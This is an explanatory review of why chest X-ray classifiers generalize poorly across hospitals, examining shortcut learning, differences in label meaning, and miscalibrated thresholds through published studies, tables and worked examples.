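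Critics can fairly object that this was an extreme case. The authors call the design "near worst-case" confounding, and no hospital dataset of ordinary findings looks like it. Their second test, meant to be less extreme, had the same problem. They trained on Spanish images alone, with positives and negatives from the same region, and again found a large drop in performance elsewhere. But the negatives came from PadChest, which has images from one hospital up to 2017, and the positives came from a newer collection covering several hospitals, so source and label still coincided perfectly.

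### Contrast, sharpness and a fairer COVID-19 dataset

Researchers can crop or paint over markers, but differences in contrast and sharpness are harder to remove. They depend on the scanner and its software and affect the whole image, and the signs of disease are themselves patterns of contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure whether a dataset contains such cues.

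Researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, split them randomly into two halves, and altered the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart can learn only about sharpness, since none of the patients is ill. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way. If either network can separate the positive from the negative images in a COVID-19 dataset, the two groups must differ in something other than disease.

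On COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled from several sources, the sharpness network reached an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast network 0.81, although neither had been trained on any COVID-19 cases. On three datasets that medical institutions collected, their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. The positive and negative patients in the Henry Ford data came from the same hospitals during the same eight months, and a PCR test determined each label. The researchers tested both classifiers on the three institutional datasets.

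| Training data | In-domain | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC (many US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the perfect in-domain score performed far worse than the other everywhere else. The comparison does not isolate the effect of contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx differs from the Henry Ford data in many other ways, including its markers. Choosing Henry Ford also made a good result more likely, because an earlier model trained on its images was already known to do well at outside hospitals.

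Even so, this is the best available answer to the complaint that COVID-19 was a special case. It supports the shortcut explanation, because the large drop is absent when patients with and without the disease come from the same place. But a network trained at a single health system lost no more than 0.03 elsewhere, which limits how much shortcuts can explain. Data on ordinary findings lie somewhere between these extremes. Patients with pneumothorax aren't collected from one hospital and everyone else from another, but within a hospital, sicker patients are still more likely to have drains, monitor cables and portable scans.

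## The view that labels mean different things in different datasets

COVID-19 has a laboratory test, so a positive case means much the same in Michigan as in Valencia, but most findings on a chest X-ray have no such test. Whether an image is labelled as showing consolidation depends on how a radiologist judges and describes it, and in the large public datasets usually also on a program that extracts labels from the radiologist's report. If any of this differs between two hospitals, a network trained at one can lose accuracy at the other even if it has learned no shortcuts.

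Suppose a network has learned hospital A's labels perfectly, so it scores every image that A would label positive as 1 and every other image as 0. Hospital B applies the same label differently. Half of B's positive images would be negative at A, and 5% of its negative images would be positive at A. The network's AUROC is 1 at A. At B it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, (0.50 + 0.95)/2 = 0.725. Training on more images from A or removing shortcuts would not raise the AUROC at B, because the network already makes no mistakes by A's standard.

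Cohen and colleagues argued in 2020 that differences in what labels mean, a form of concept shift, deserve more attention than differences in the images, which earlier work had mostly studied. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis*, compared the distribution of pixel brightness in four public datasets. They found that the brighter end differed somewhat between centres, which they thought might lower accuracy. Only CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR had similar distributions. Those two datasets also share a labelling program, so if a model trained on one does well on the other, either the similar images or the shared labelling could explain it.

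### Which findings carry over

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate model on each of ChestX-ray14, PadChest, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested each model on all four datasets. They also tested the models on the Indiana images and on two sets of NIH images that radiologists had relabelled by eye, known as the Google and Kaggle sets. They matched the datasets' labels by hand on 18 shared findings, a step called label harmonisation. They kept one frontal image per patient. Each model averaged the outputs of three networks to reduce the effect of chance in training.

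They also wanted to rule out badly placed thresholds as a cause. A model whose best threshold is 0.5 on NIH images might need 0.8 on PadChest, where a score of 0.79 should then count as negative. For each finding and each test set, they therefore found the best threshold using the test labels themselves, and rescaled the scores so that this threshold fell at 0.5. No clinic could do this, since it requires the answers, but it gives every model its best possible operating point. (The step matters when comparing yes-or-no answers. It doesn't change a single network's AUROC.)

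Predictions of cardiomegaly, edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and effusion carried over best to other datasets. Predictions of atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity did reasonably well, and those of infiltration, a loose term for material that has spread into the lung, did worst. The model trained on NIH data did poorly on pneumonia, and models trained on other hospitals' data did poorly on pneumonia in the NIH data but well on it elsewhere. Since the NIH images posed no such problem for effusion, the NIH pneumonia label is a likely cause.

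A vague definition explains the poor results for infiltration better than the number of examples does. Cohen and colleagues had 3,604 positive images for infiltration from the NIH and 4,438 from PadChest, but only 82 and 108 for edema, which generalized well. Rafferty and Rajan later left infiltration off their list of shared findings because they considered it too broad to match between datasets.

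### Uneven results have more than one explanation

From this pattern, Cohen and colleagues draw a general inference. If only the images had shifted, they write, it would be "unexpected" for over half of the findings to do well while the rest varied widely. (Their own list of findings that did well or reasonably well has eight of the 18.)

The inference is weak, because a change in the images can also affect some findings more than others. An enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) has a large outline that stays visible when the image is shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, the size used in this experiment. A small nodule or a hairline fracture may cover only a few pixels, and a scanner setting that blurs the image slightly could erase it. A new scanner could therefore make a classifier much worse at detecting nodules but not cardiomegaly, even if both hospitals labelled them identically. The two explanations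 are also hard to separate by looking at which findings the classifier misjudges, because large and distinct findings are probably the ones that radiologists define most consistently.

In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) changed the images but kept the labels. They displayed the CheXpert test X-rays on an ordinary computer monitor, and a physician photographed each one with a phone, at five seconds per image. The photos had slight tilts, glare and ripple patterns. Eight models from different teams then classified the originals and the photos.

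| Finding | Fall in AUROC | Fall in MCC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.013 | 0.063 (0.036 to 0.084) |
| Pleural effusion | 0.011 | 0.049 (0.020 to 0.070) |
| Consolidation | 0.005 | 0.020 (−0.011 to 0.047) |
| Atelectasis | 0.003 | 0.012 (−0.016 to 0.041) |
| Edema | 0.009 | −0.006 (−0.039 to 0.033) |

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between a model's yes-or-no predictions and the labels. The photos clearly lowered MCC for cardiomegaly but did not lower it for edema, so a change in images alone can affect some findings more than others. The evidence from AUROC is weaker because all the drops are small and their intervals overlap.

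The result undermines the inference but doesn't support the rival explanation. Using phone photographs of X-rays hurt performance most on cardiomegaly and effusion, which were among the findings that carried over best between hospitals. The cause of the failure on infiltration in Cohen and colleagues' tests therefore did not affect classifiers in the same way as phone photography, though scanners may differ in other ways.

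### Models that agree and models that are right

Cohen and colleagues also compared the models with each other, using Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater marks a finding on 10% of images, they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. κ is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

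Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points agreed with a κ of 0.75 to 0.86, which is roughly the highest agreement to expect between models trained on different datasets. Models trained on different datasets agreed poorly on uncommon findings. Some pairs of models disagreed even though both had a high AUROC, and others agreed even though both had a low one.

The first of these results can occur without concept shift. If a finding is present in 5% of images, and two models each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity with unrelated errors, each model makes far more false alarms than correct detections, mostly on different patients. The models agree on 68% of images, but chance alone would give 65%, so κ is only about 0.10. Real models share some errors and would agree more, but κ is still likely to be low for a rare finding.

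If models trained at two different hospitals give the same answers for a third hospital's images, and the third hospital's labels contradict both, the labels are a plausible cause. But the models could also agree because they learned the same shortcut, such as relying on chest drains, which are a useful cue at more than one hospital.

Cohen and colleagues also trained one network with 90 outputs, one for each of 18 findings in each of five sets of labels. Two of the sets came from MIMIC-CXR, which was labelled by two programs. Every output used the same 1,024 image features but had its own weights. A penalty pushed the weights for each finding to be the same across datasets, but the weights for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still differed. Cohen and colleagues take this to mean that the same features corresponded to different labels in different datasets. They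 may be right, but each output's weights were trained only on images from its own hospital, so differences between the images could also have kept the weights different.

"On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction" recommends treating each output as defined by its training data, so that a model trained on the NIH dataset predicts "NIH Pneumonia" rather than pneumonia in general. It also advises against fine-tuning a model on local labels, because the model might learn only local labeling habits.

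### One image, two labels

The relabelled NIH images give better evidence, because any difference between two sets of labels for the same images must come from the labelling. For pneumonia, the F1 score between the NIH labels and the new ones was as low as 0.10. But the disagreement is smaller than this score suggests, because the Kaggle radiologists had marked lung opacity, and Cohen and colleagues counted each mark as pneumonia too. About 32% of the Kaggle images are positive, while only 1.2% of the whole NIH collection is labelled with pneumonia. With shares so far apart, F1 would be low even if every NIH pneumonia were among the Kaggle positives. Part of the concept shift therefore came from harmonisation, which gave two different findings the same name.

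Opacity is a fairer test because radiologists in both relabelling projects labelled it by looking at the images. Their labels agreed much better, with an F1 score of 0.73, but were still far from interchangeable.

Irvin and colleagues collected two sets of labels for the 500 CheXpert test studies, one from a panel of five radiologists and one from another radiologist who labelled the report impressions without seeing the images. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared the two sets. Because a radiologist labelled the reports, software errors could not contribute to the disagreement. The average κ over eight labels was still only 0.31 if every uncertain label counted as a disagreement and 0.43 if every one counted as an agreement. κ was 0.51 to 0.61 for effusion and 0.29 to 0.34 for cardiomegaly.

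Agreement was lowest for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the tissue around it), with a κ of at most 0.10. In 223 of the 500 studies, the panel marked it and the report reader did not. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the labeling instructions. Report readers had to mark only the most specific finding, so if a report mentioned cardiomegaly, they left the broader label blank, and a blank counted as negative. The panel marked each finding separately, so the same label meant something different to them than to the report readers.

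### The Cambridge comparison

Fytas and colleagues published the most thorough comparison in July 2026. They took 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with a frontal X-ray and its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without clinical history and the reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. For a second test, two radiologists labelled 735 images from MIMIC-CXR in Boston. The Findings section of each report, which describes what the radiologist observed, was labelled separately from the Impression. Nobody settled disagreements about the Boston images, so Fytas and colleagues generally counted a finding as present if either reader had marked it.

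The table gives weighted κ for the four findings with enough cases. A disagreement between "uncertain" and "positive" counts less than one between "negative" and "positive".

| Comparison | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge: two readers, images | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Cambridge: two readers, reports | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
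| Cambridge: images against reports | 0.23–0.25 | 0.22–0.24 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Boston: two readers, images | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Boston: Findings against Impression | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Boston: images against Findings | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Boston: images against Impression | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Two people who read the same report nearly always agree on what it states. People agree much less about what an image shows, and image labels often don't match report labels. The mismatch is clearest for consolidation, where report labels agreed poorly with image labels (0.22 to 0.24). The report readers agreed almost perfectly with each other about consolidation (0.94), so careless reading can't explain the mismatch.

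The direction of the mismatch also varies by finding. For atelectasis, 123 of the 165 cases marked on the images were not confirmed in the Cambridge reports. For consolidation, the image readers did not confirm 93 of the 148 cases from the reports. No single correction, such as a lower threshold for every finding, would make the two sets of labels agree.

Even the Findings and Impression sections of the same report often disagree, with an average κ of 0.34 over the four findings. (The paper's text gives 0.31, which doesn't match its table.) Much of this is because the Impression is a summary and leaves some findings out. In the Boston reports, the Findings sections mention atelectasis as present in 179 cases and the Impressions in 98. This affects the public MIMIC-CXR labels, because the labelling program used the Impression of some reports and other sections of the rest. Two patients with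 the same small atelectasis can therefore get different labels if only one of their reports has an Impression.

### Different labels, different winners

Fytas and colleagues then ran 34 models on the Cambridge images and calculated each AUROC three times, once with the image labels and once with each reader's report labels.

| Average AUROC of 34 models | Image labels | Report labels, reader 1 | Report labels, reader 2 |
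|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Consolidation | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Lung opacity | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The averages understate the effect of the labels on useful models, because they include several models that were never trained to detect a given finding and so score 0.50 on it regardless of the labels. For consolidation, a network trained on CheXpert scored 0.90 with the image labels and 0.77 with the report labels. This 0.13 gap is larger than the one Zech and colleagues found between the NIH and Mount Sinai networks on Mount Sinai images, although the patients and scanners were the same for both of the network's scores.

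The comparison is imperfect because Fytas and colleagues left out uncertain labels, and the image readers were uncertain more often. The image-based test therefore lost more of the difficult images, which probably made it easier. For lung opacity, it lost 47 images, compared with one or two when the report labels were used. For consolidation, it lost 21, compared with 13 or six, which is too few to explain much of the gap.

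The choice of labels also changed which model ranked first. For atelectasis, a fine-tuned version of GLoRIA, a model first trained to match X-rays with their reports, ranked first with the labels either reader took from the reports but ninth with the image labels. MRM, a similar model, ranked first with the image labels and fourth with the report labels. For consolidation, the CheXpert network that ranked first with the image labels fell to 13th with the report labels. The rankings for effusion were much more stable.

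Many models score almost the same, so small differences in score can cause these large changes in rank. GLoRIA fell to ninth place on atelectasis, but it scored only 0.04 below MRM (0.73 against 0.77), and their confidence intervals overlap.

The consolidation result is harder to dismiss as chance, because Fytas and colleagues had fine-tuned all the models that overtook the CheXpert network on about 13,000 other Cambridge images, with labels that a program had taken from the reports. Before fine-tuning, a network trained on six public datasets scored 0.88 with the image labels and 0.75 with the first reader's report labels. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.85 and 0.78. It agreed more with the hospital's reports and less with what radiologists saw on the images, as the concept-shift explanation predicts. However, the changes are small, and some weaker networks improved on both sets of labels.

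### What 49% agreement measures

Rafferty and Rajan tested whether radiologists agree with the public labels. Two board-certified radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. They agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels on MIMIC-CXR, and with 49% and 50% on CheXpert.

Agreement across these datasets is probably higher than the audit's rate of about half, because the audit took 20 images per label and so gave rare, troublesome labels as much weight as common, reliable ones. "No finding" had 75% to 85% agreement and made up a sixth of the audit, but it accounts for 45% of the MIMIC-CXR images in Rafferty and Rajan's main experiment. If each label is weighted by its share of the images in that experiment, agreement rises to 69% and 73% on MIMIC-CXR, and to 55% and 57% on CheXpert. The true figures are probably higher still, because Rafferty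 and Rajan had already removed some images from the most common classes.

The sampling also tests mainly positive labels, which are the most likely to be wrong when a finding is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and a program finds all 20 but wrongly marks ten other reports as positive. It has labelled 99% of the reports correctly, but an audit of only its positive labels would show 67% agreement, because ten of the 30 are wrong. The sampling is also unlikely to catch findings that the program missed, since those images mostly carry some other label.

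Results for single labels are very uncertain. With 20 images, an observed agreement of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 22% to 61%. The worst results on MIMIC-CXR, 15% and 30%, were for "lung cancer", a label the dataset doesn't have. Rafferty and Rajan had renamed its "lung lesion" label on a radiologist's advice, so a program that correctly marks a harmless lesion would fail that test.

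### Three causes of disagreement

Extraction errors arise when a program misreads a report. In one of Rafferty and Rajan's examples, the radiologist wrote that there was no definite consolidation "to suggest pneumonia", but the program marked pneumonia as present. They checked the reports for the images where at least one of their radiologists had rejected the label. In MIMIC-CXR, the report supported the radiologists in 61 cases, the label in eight and neither in five. (These add up to 74, although the paper counts 71 images.) For CheXpert, the numbers were 64, five and one. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that extraction errors are a major source of the noise.

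*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) suggests instead that more information is lost between the image and the report than between the report and the label. Two groups of radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest X-ray studies, most of them with at least one finding in the report. On whether a study was abnormal, the F1 score was 0.83 between program and report and 0.69 between report and image. The two results are compatible because an audit that starts from positive labels will find a program's false positives, whereas many of the disagreements that Jain and colleagues counted were findings visible on the image but absent from the report.

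The second cause is that radiologists read the same image differently. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists disagreed with each other on about 20% of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing or couldn't make out the finding. In the Google relabelling, the three readers did not all agree about opacity on 10% of the images. Better software can't resolve these differences. Some are mistakes, and others come from different cutoffs, as when one radiologist calls a slight blunting at the edge of the lung an effusion and another considers it normal.

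The third cause is clinical context, which a radiologist has when writing a report and an image reader lacks. One CheXpert report describes "decreased pulmonary edema". Its author was comparing the image with an earlier one, and some fluid presumably remained. The panel saw only the later image and marked edema as absent. Context can also lead a radiologist to leave out a finding. Jain and colleagues note that radiologists in intensive care, who see a patient's X-rays daily, often don't mention an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) unless something has changed. In 101 of the 500 studies, the panel marked cardiomegaly and the report reader did not. Context also seems to explain much of the trouble with consolidation. The same white patch could be infection, fluid or blood, and a radiologist who knows the patient has a fever can choose a more specific word, while an image reader might write only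 "opacity".

Each cause affects a network differently. A network can average over many extraction errors if they are random, but it may learn the errors if they follow phrases common in one hospital's reports. A difference in cutoffs moves the boundary between positive and negative. Missing context limits how accurate any image-only network can be, because the network must give the same score to two patients with identical X-rays even if only one has a fever.

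None of these causes necessarily produces a gap between hospitals. If two hospitals' labels are noisy in the same way and to the same degree, a network will score lower at both, but moving between them will not lower its score further. Concept shift requires the labelling to differ, and most of the evidence here compares two ways of labelling one hospital's images. This evidence applies most directly when a network moves from report-derived labels to image-derived ones, for example from CheXpert to VinDr-CXR. It is less relevant to a move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, where the same program extracted labels from both sets of reports, although the wards and the radiologists' habits still differed.

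### Why image-derived labels are not automatically the truth

When a report disagrees with the panel of radiologists who looked at the image, either may be right. Jain and colleagues use the panel's labels as ground truth, and they found at least one report that had missed an effusion. But the person who wrote the report usually knew more than the panel did, so a "trace residual" effusion may be real even if nobody would diagnose it from a single image. Fytas and colleagues conclude that the panel's labels record what a radiologist can see on the X-ray alone, while labels from reports record what a clinician concluded with the rest of the record at hand.

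Models often score higher with labels made by reading the images, but this doesn't mean those labels are more accurate. The readers and the models work from the same limited information, so they will tend to miss the same things. A CT scan or a laboratory test could show that both were wrong.

Image labels also depend on who provides them. On the Cambridge images, one radiologist marked atelectasis in 44 cases and the other in 165. The final labels have exactly the same numbers of positive, uncertain and negative cases as the second reader's, so the senior radiologist apparently sided with that reader throughout, which would make the final atelectasis labels one person's opinion. On the 735 Boston images, one reader marked cardiomegaly in 27 cases and the other in nine, while the Findings sections recorded it in 188. The Boston radiologists may have reported it too readily or the readers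 too rarely. The images can't settle which, because the disagreement is about how large a heart can be and still count as normal.

A disagreement about the cutoff for cardiomegaly may not affect AUROC. A network that ranks images by the heart's width relative to the chest's has an AUROC of 1 whether a hospital's cutoff is 50% or 55%. This may explain why cardiomegaly was among the findings that carried over best, even though one consultant in Cambridge marked it on 153 of 650 images and another marked it on only 21 of the same images. The difference between hospitals would appear only once someone chose a threshold for the network's scores.

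## The view that models carry over and only their thresholds need resetting

Two radiologists can use different cutoffs for an enlarged heart and still agree on whose heart is larger. The third explanation is that a network's scores can likewise still rank patients well at a new hospital, even if the old threshold no longer fits. On this view, most of the apparent failure there comes from that threshold, a different share of sick people, or a test set that radiologists would also find harder.

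Suppose a new scanner changes every score s to h(s), where h is any increasing function. The AUROC stays the same, as it did when every score in the effusion example was halved. If the patients are otherwise alike, a clinic can restore the old sensitivity and specificity exactly by changing its threshold from t to h(t), without retraining the network.

### A harder test set or a worse model

A network can score lower at a second hospital because it works less well there or because the second test set is harder. Having radiologists read the same images can help show which explanation is right. They don't rely on shortcuts learned from the first hospital's scanner, so if their scores also fall, the second test set is probably harder.

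Rajpurkar and colleagues used this design in the second half of *CheXternal*, their 2021 study with the phone photographs. The same eight models, all entries in a public CheXpert competition, classified 420 frontal X-rays from the NIH without further training. These models are now several generations old, but few later studies have compared models with radiologists at both the training hospital and another one. The table gives the average MCC (the correlation between yes-or-no answers and labels) for the models and for radiologists.

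| Finding | Models, Stanford | Radiologists, Stanford | Models, NIH | Radiologists, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.517 | 0.492 |
| Atelectasis | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.621 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| Edema | 0.550 | 0.507 | 0.662 | 0.618 |
| Consolidation | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.551 | 0.455 |
| Average | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.537 |

For cardiomegaly, the models' score fell by 0.126 and the radiologists' by 0.074. If the radiologists' fall measures how much harder the NIH set was, about three fifths of the models' fall reflects the harder set rather than a failure to generalize. The other 0.052 is a loss the radiologists did not share, though it could be chance. The models' lead over the radiologists shrank from 0.077 (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.135) to 0.025 (−0.028 to 0.078), and these intervals overlap.

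Comparing models with radiologists is especially useful with MCC, because MCC depends on how common a finding is and the comparison removes much of that effect. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an MCC of 0.70 if half the images are positive, 0.56 if a tenth are and 0.45 if a twentieth are. Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled the NIH images to include at least 50 cases of each finding by the original labels, or 12% of the set. This may be why both models and radiologists scored higher on consolidation there than in the Stanford test set, where it was rare.

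On average, the models matched the radiologists at Stanford and beat them at the NIH, where five of the eight were significantly better and none was significantly worse. Rajpurkar and colleagues contrast this with the pneumonia results of Zech and colleagues, and suggest that larger and better public datasets may have helped newer models generalize.

The main weakness is that different radiologists read the two sets. If the NIH group was less skilled, or applied its cutoffs differently from the radiologists who set the reference labels, the models would look better by comparison. The 420 images were also chosen to contain many findings, so they don't represent routine practice. The paper doesn't explain how the models' scores were converted to yes-or-no answers, so readers can't tell whether thresholds chosen at Stanford still worked at the NIH.

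### One edema in 121

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested the thresholds directly. They trained a DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer on NIH images. For each finding, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score on NIH validation images and kept it fixed. They then tested both networks on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 frontal CheXpert images from Stanford and 3,000 VinDr-CXR images from Hanoi. Panels of radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images.

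Both models ranked X-rays nearly as well at Stanford as at the NIH, and better in Hanoi. Over the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford labels share, the DenseNet's average AUROC was 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford, and the transformer's fell from 0.844 to 0.803. Over the ten findings that Chapagai and colleagues could test in Hanoi, the DenseNet's average rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893, which they attribute to cleaner labels, and the transformer's rose from 0.817 to 0.886.

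The thresholds carried over much less well. The DenseNet's sensitivity for edema was 0.424 at the NIH and 0.008 at Stanford, where it found one of the 121 images with edema. Its sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136. Yet its AUROC at Stanford was above 0.82 for both findings. The transformer found none of the edema at Stanford, although its AUROC for edema there was 0.76.

In an invented example, the network scores ten patients at each hospital, four with edema and six without, and the old hospital uses a threshold of 0.50.

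| Hospital | Scores with edema | Scores without edema | AUROC | Found / cleared at 0.50 | Found / cleared at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.96 | 3 of 4 / 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 / 4 of 6 |
| New | 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.12 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.92 | 0 of 4 / 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 / 6 of 6 |

At the new hospital, the network ranks 22 of the 24 pairs correctly, compared with 23 at the old one. But all its scores are lower there, so a threshold of 0.50 misses every case. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 restores the old results in full. At the old hospital, a threshold of 0.22 would produce two false alarms.

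The difference in prevalence can't explain the missed edema. Edema was present on 2.2% of the NIH test images and 16.8% of the Stanford ones, which is a good reason to use a lower threshold at Stanford, but a change in prevalence alone leaves sensitivity the same. Images with edema must have scored lower at Stanford than at the NIH, and the study doesn't establish why. The scanners may have differed. The Stanford panel may also have marked mild edema that NIH radiologists would not have mentioned in their reports, and mild cases tend to score lower.

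Each finding needs its own threshold adjustment at each hospital. Lowering every threshold would be wrong because some sensitivities rose. The transformer's sensitivity went from 0.495 to 0.700 for atelectasis at Stanford and from 0.202 to 0.447 for fibrosis in Hanoi.

A rough model shows how much such an adjustment could recover. Suppose the scores of patients with and without a finding follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

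AUROC = Φ(d/√2)  and  sensitivity = Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(specificity)).

The DenseNet's AUROC for edema at Stanford was 0.83, which gives d = 1.35. The best balanced threshold would then have a sensitivity and specificity of about 75% each. This is far better than finding one case in 121, but the model would still flag about a quarter of the patients without edema.

The Stanford averages depend partly on very few cases. Only 10 images show a lesion, 16 a pneumothorax and 19 pneumonia, and each of these findings counts for an eighth of the average. The results for edema and cardiomegaly, with 121 and 220 positive images, are much more reliable.

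### Thirteen hospitals in Thailand

Small test sets are less of a problem for Inspectra CXR, a commercial system that Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*. They developed it with images from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok and tested it on 19,871 held-out images from Siriraj and 5,992 images from 13 hospitals across Thailand. Radiologists checked the labels in both test sets. They set the threshold for each finding using Siriraj's validation images. The table gives the averages over all nine findings and the results for five of them.

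| Finding | AUROC, Siriraj → 13 hospitals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.998 → 0.983 | 91.1% → 66.9% | 99.3% → 98.9% |
| Edema | 1.000 → 0.987 | 95.8% → 77.4% | 99.97% → 99.6% |
| Nodule | 0.991 → 0.936 | 92.3% → 74.7% | 97.2% → 94.6% |
| Pleural effusion | 1.000 → 0.993 | 97.6% → 90.7% | 99.8% → 98.6% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.994 → 0.963 | 89.5% → 86.2% | 98.5% → 92.0% |
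| Average of nine | 0.994 → 0.970 | 92.4% → 82.2% | 98.6% → 95.9% |

Chamveha and colleagues point out that AUROC fell by only 0.024 while sensitivity fell by ten percentage points. They conclude that the threshold was wrong for the new hospitals and that the system separates sick from healthy patients nearly as well as before.

The table doesn't fully support this view. Moving a threshold trades sensitivity against specificity, so if the threshold were the only problem, one should have risen as the other fell, but both fell for all nine findings. The change in AUROC is also larger than it looks, because the score was close to its maximum. The system put 0.6% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order at Siriraj and 3.0% at the other hospitals, five times the rate.

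The bell-curve model leads to the same conclusion. With an AUROC of 0.970 and the observed specificity of 95.9%, it predicts a sensitivity of 82%, which is what the system achieved. A lower threshold could bring sensitivity back to 92%, but specificity would drop to about 89%, well short of the 98.6% at Siriraj. (This is only a rough guide, since it treats the averages of nine findings as if they belonged to one.)

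Resetting the threshold would solve most of the problem for atelectasis but not for nodules. The same calculation suggests that a new threshold for atelectasis could restore the old sensitivity of 91% while keeping specificity at about 95%. For nodules, restoring a sensitivity of 92% would cut specificity to about 77%, because the ranking itself got worse.

Chamveha and colleagues caution that the 13 hospitals supplied only 118 cases of atelectasis. The new sensitivity is therefore imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 75%, so chance does not explain the fall from 91%.

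A more serious objection is that all 13 hospitals are in the same country as the training hospital. Their patients, common diseases (such as tuberculosis) and radiologists' training probably resemble Siriraj's more than those of a hospital in Boston or Alicante would. The result is good evidence about using a Thai system elsewhere in Thailand, but the ranking might hold up less well abroad. Several of the authors also work for the company that makes the system.

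### Radiologists as the yardstick, and their own operating points

Since *CheXternal*, researchers have often compared commercial systems with radiologists, with mixed results. A 2023 study tested four tools on 2,040 X-rays from four Danish hospitals. Healthcare in Europe reported that their sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90%. Radiologists did better overall, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*. In a later test on 386 patients, four of seven products detected lung nodules better than the average of 17 radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection*.

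Comparisons between radiologists and a network are harder to interpret than they seem, because radiologists who answer yes or no have one operating point, while a network can operate anywhere on its ROC curve, depending on its threshold. If their operating points differ, the network can find more disease than the radiologists without being any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

An extreme case is a tool that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. Its sensitivity was above 96% across four hospitals, but its specificity was 28%, against 91.8% for the radiology reports. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* accurately describes the difference in sensitivity, but the researchers warned that it is "not meaningful" to compare the tool's diagnostic accuracy with that of radiologists, who have to balance false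 negatives against false positives.

In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in a Japanese screening programme where two doctors read each X-ray. They studied 1,847 examinations that the programme had referred for suspected lung cancer. Three AI models found 62.5% to 77.3% of the lesions, while the first readers had found 59.3%. On normal X-rays, however, the models made 0.065 to 0.147 false marks per examination, compared with 0.002 for the first readers.

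The conditions favoured the doctors on false alarms. Yoshida and colleagues drew the normal X-rays from examinations that the programme had already judged normal, so the first readers could hardly have flagged many of them. The doctors could also look at a patient's earlier X-rays, which the models did not receive. The study, whose authors include employees of the models' developer, shows that the models can find more lesions but also raise more false alarms. It can't show whether the models or the doctors would do better at an equal rate of false alarms.

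Commercial products also differ greatly from each other. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of seven products on the same 5,235 British patients, 72 of whom had a visible lung cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, another account of the study, notes that some products found more cancers than the radiologists' reports and others found fewer. Every product was tested on the same patients, so differences in hospital or prevalence cannot explain the spread. The researchers attribute it to differences in the models' performance, but equally good models could produce a similar spread if their manufacturers chose different thresholds.

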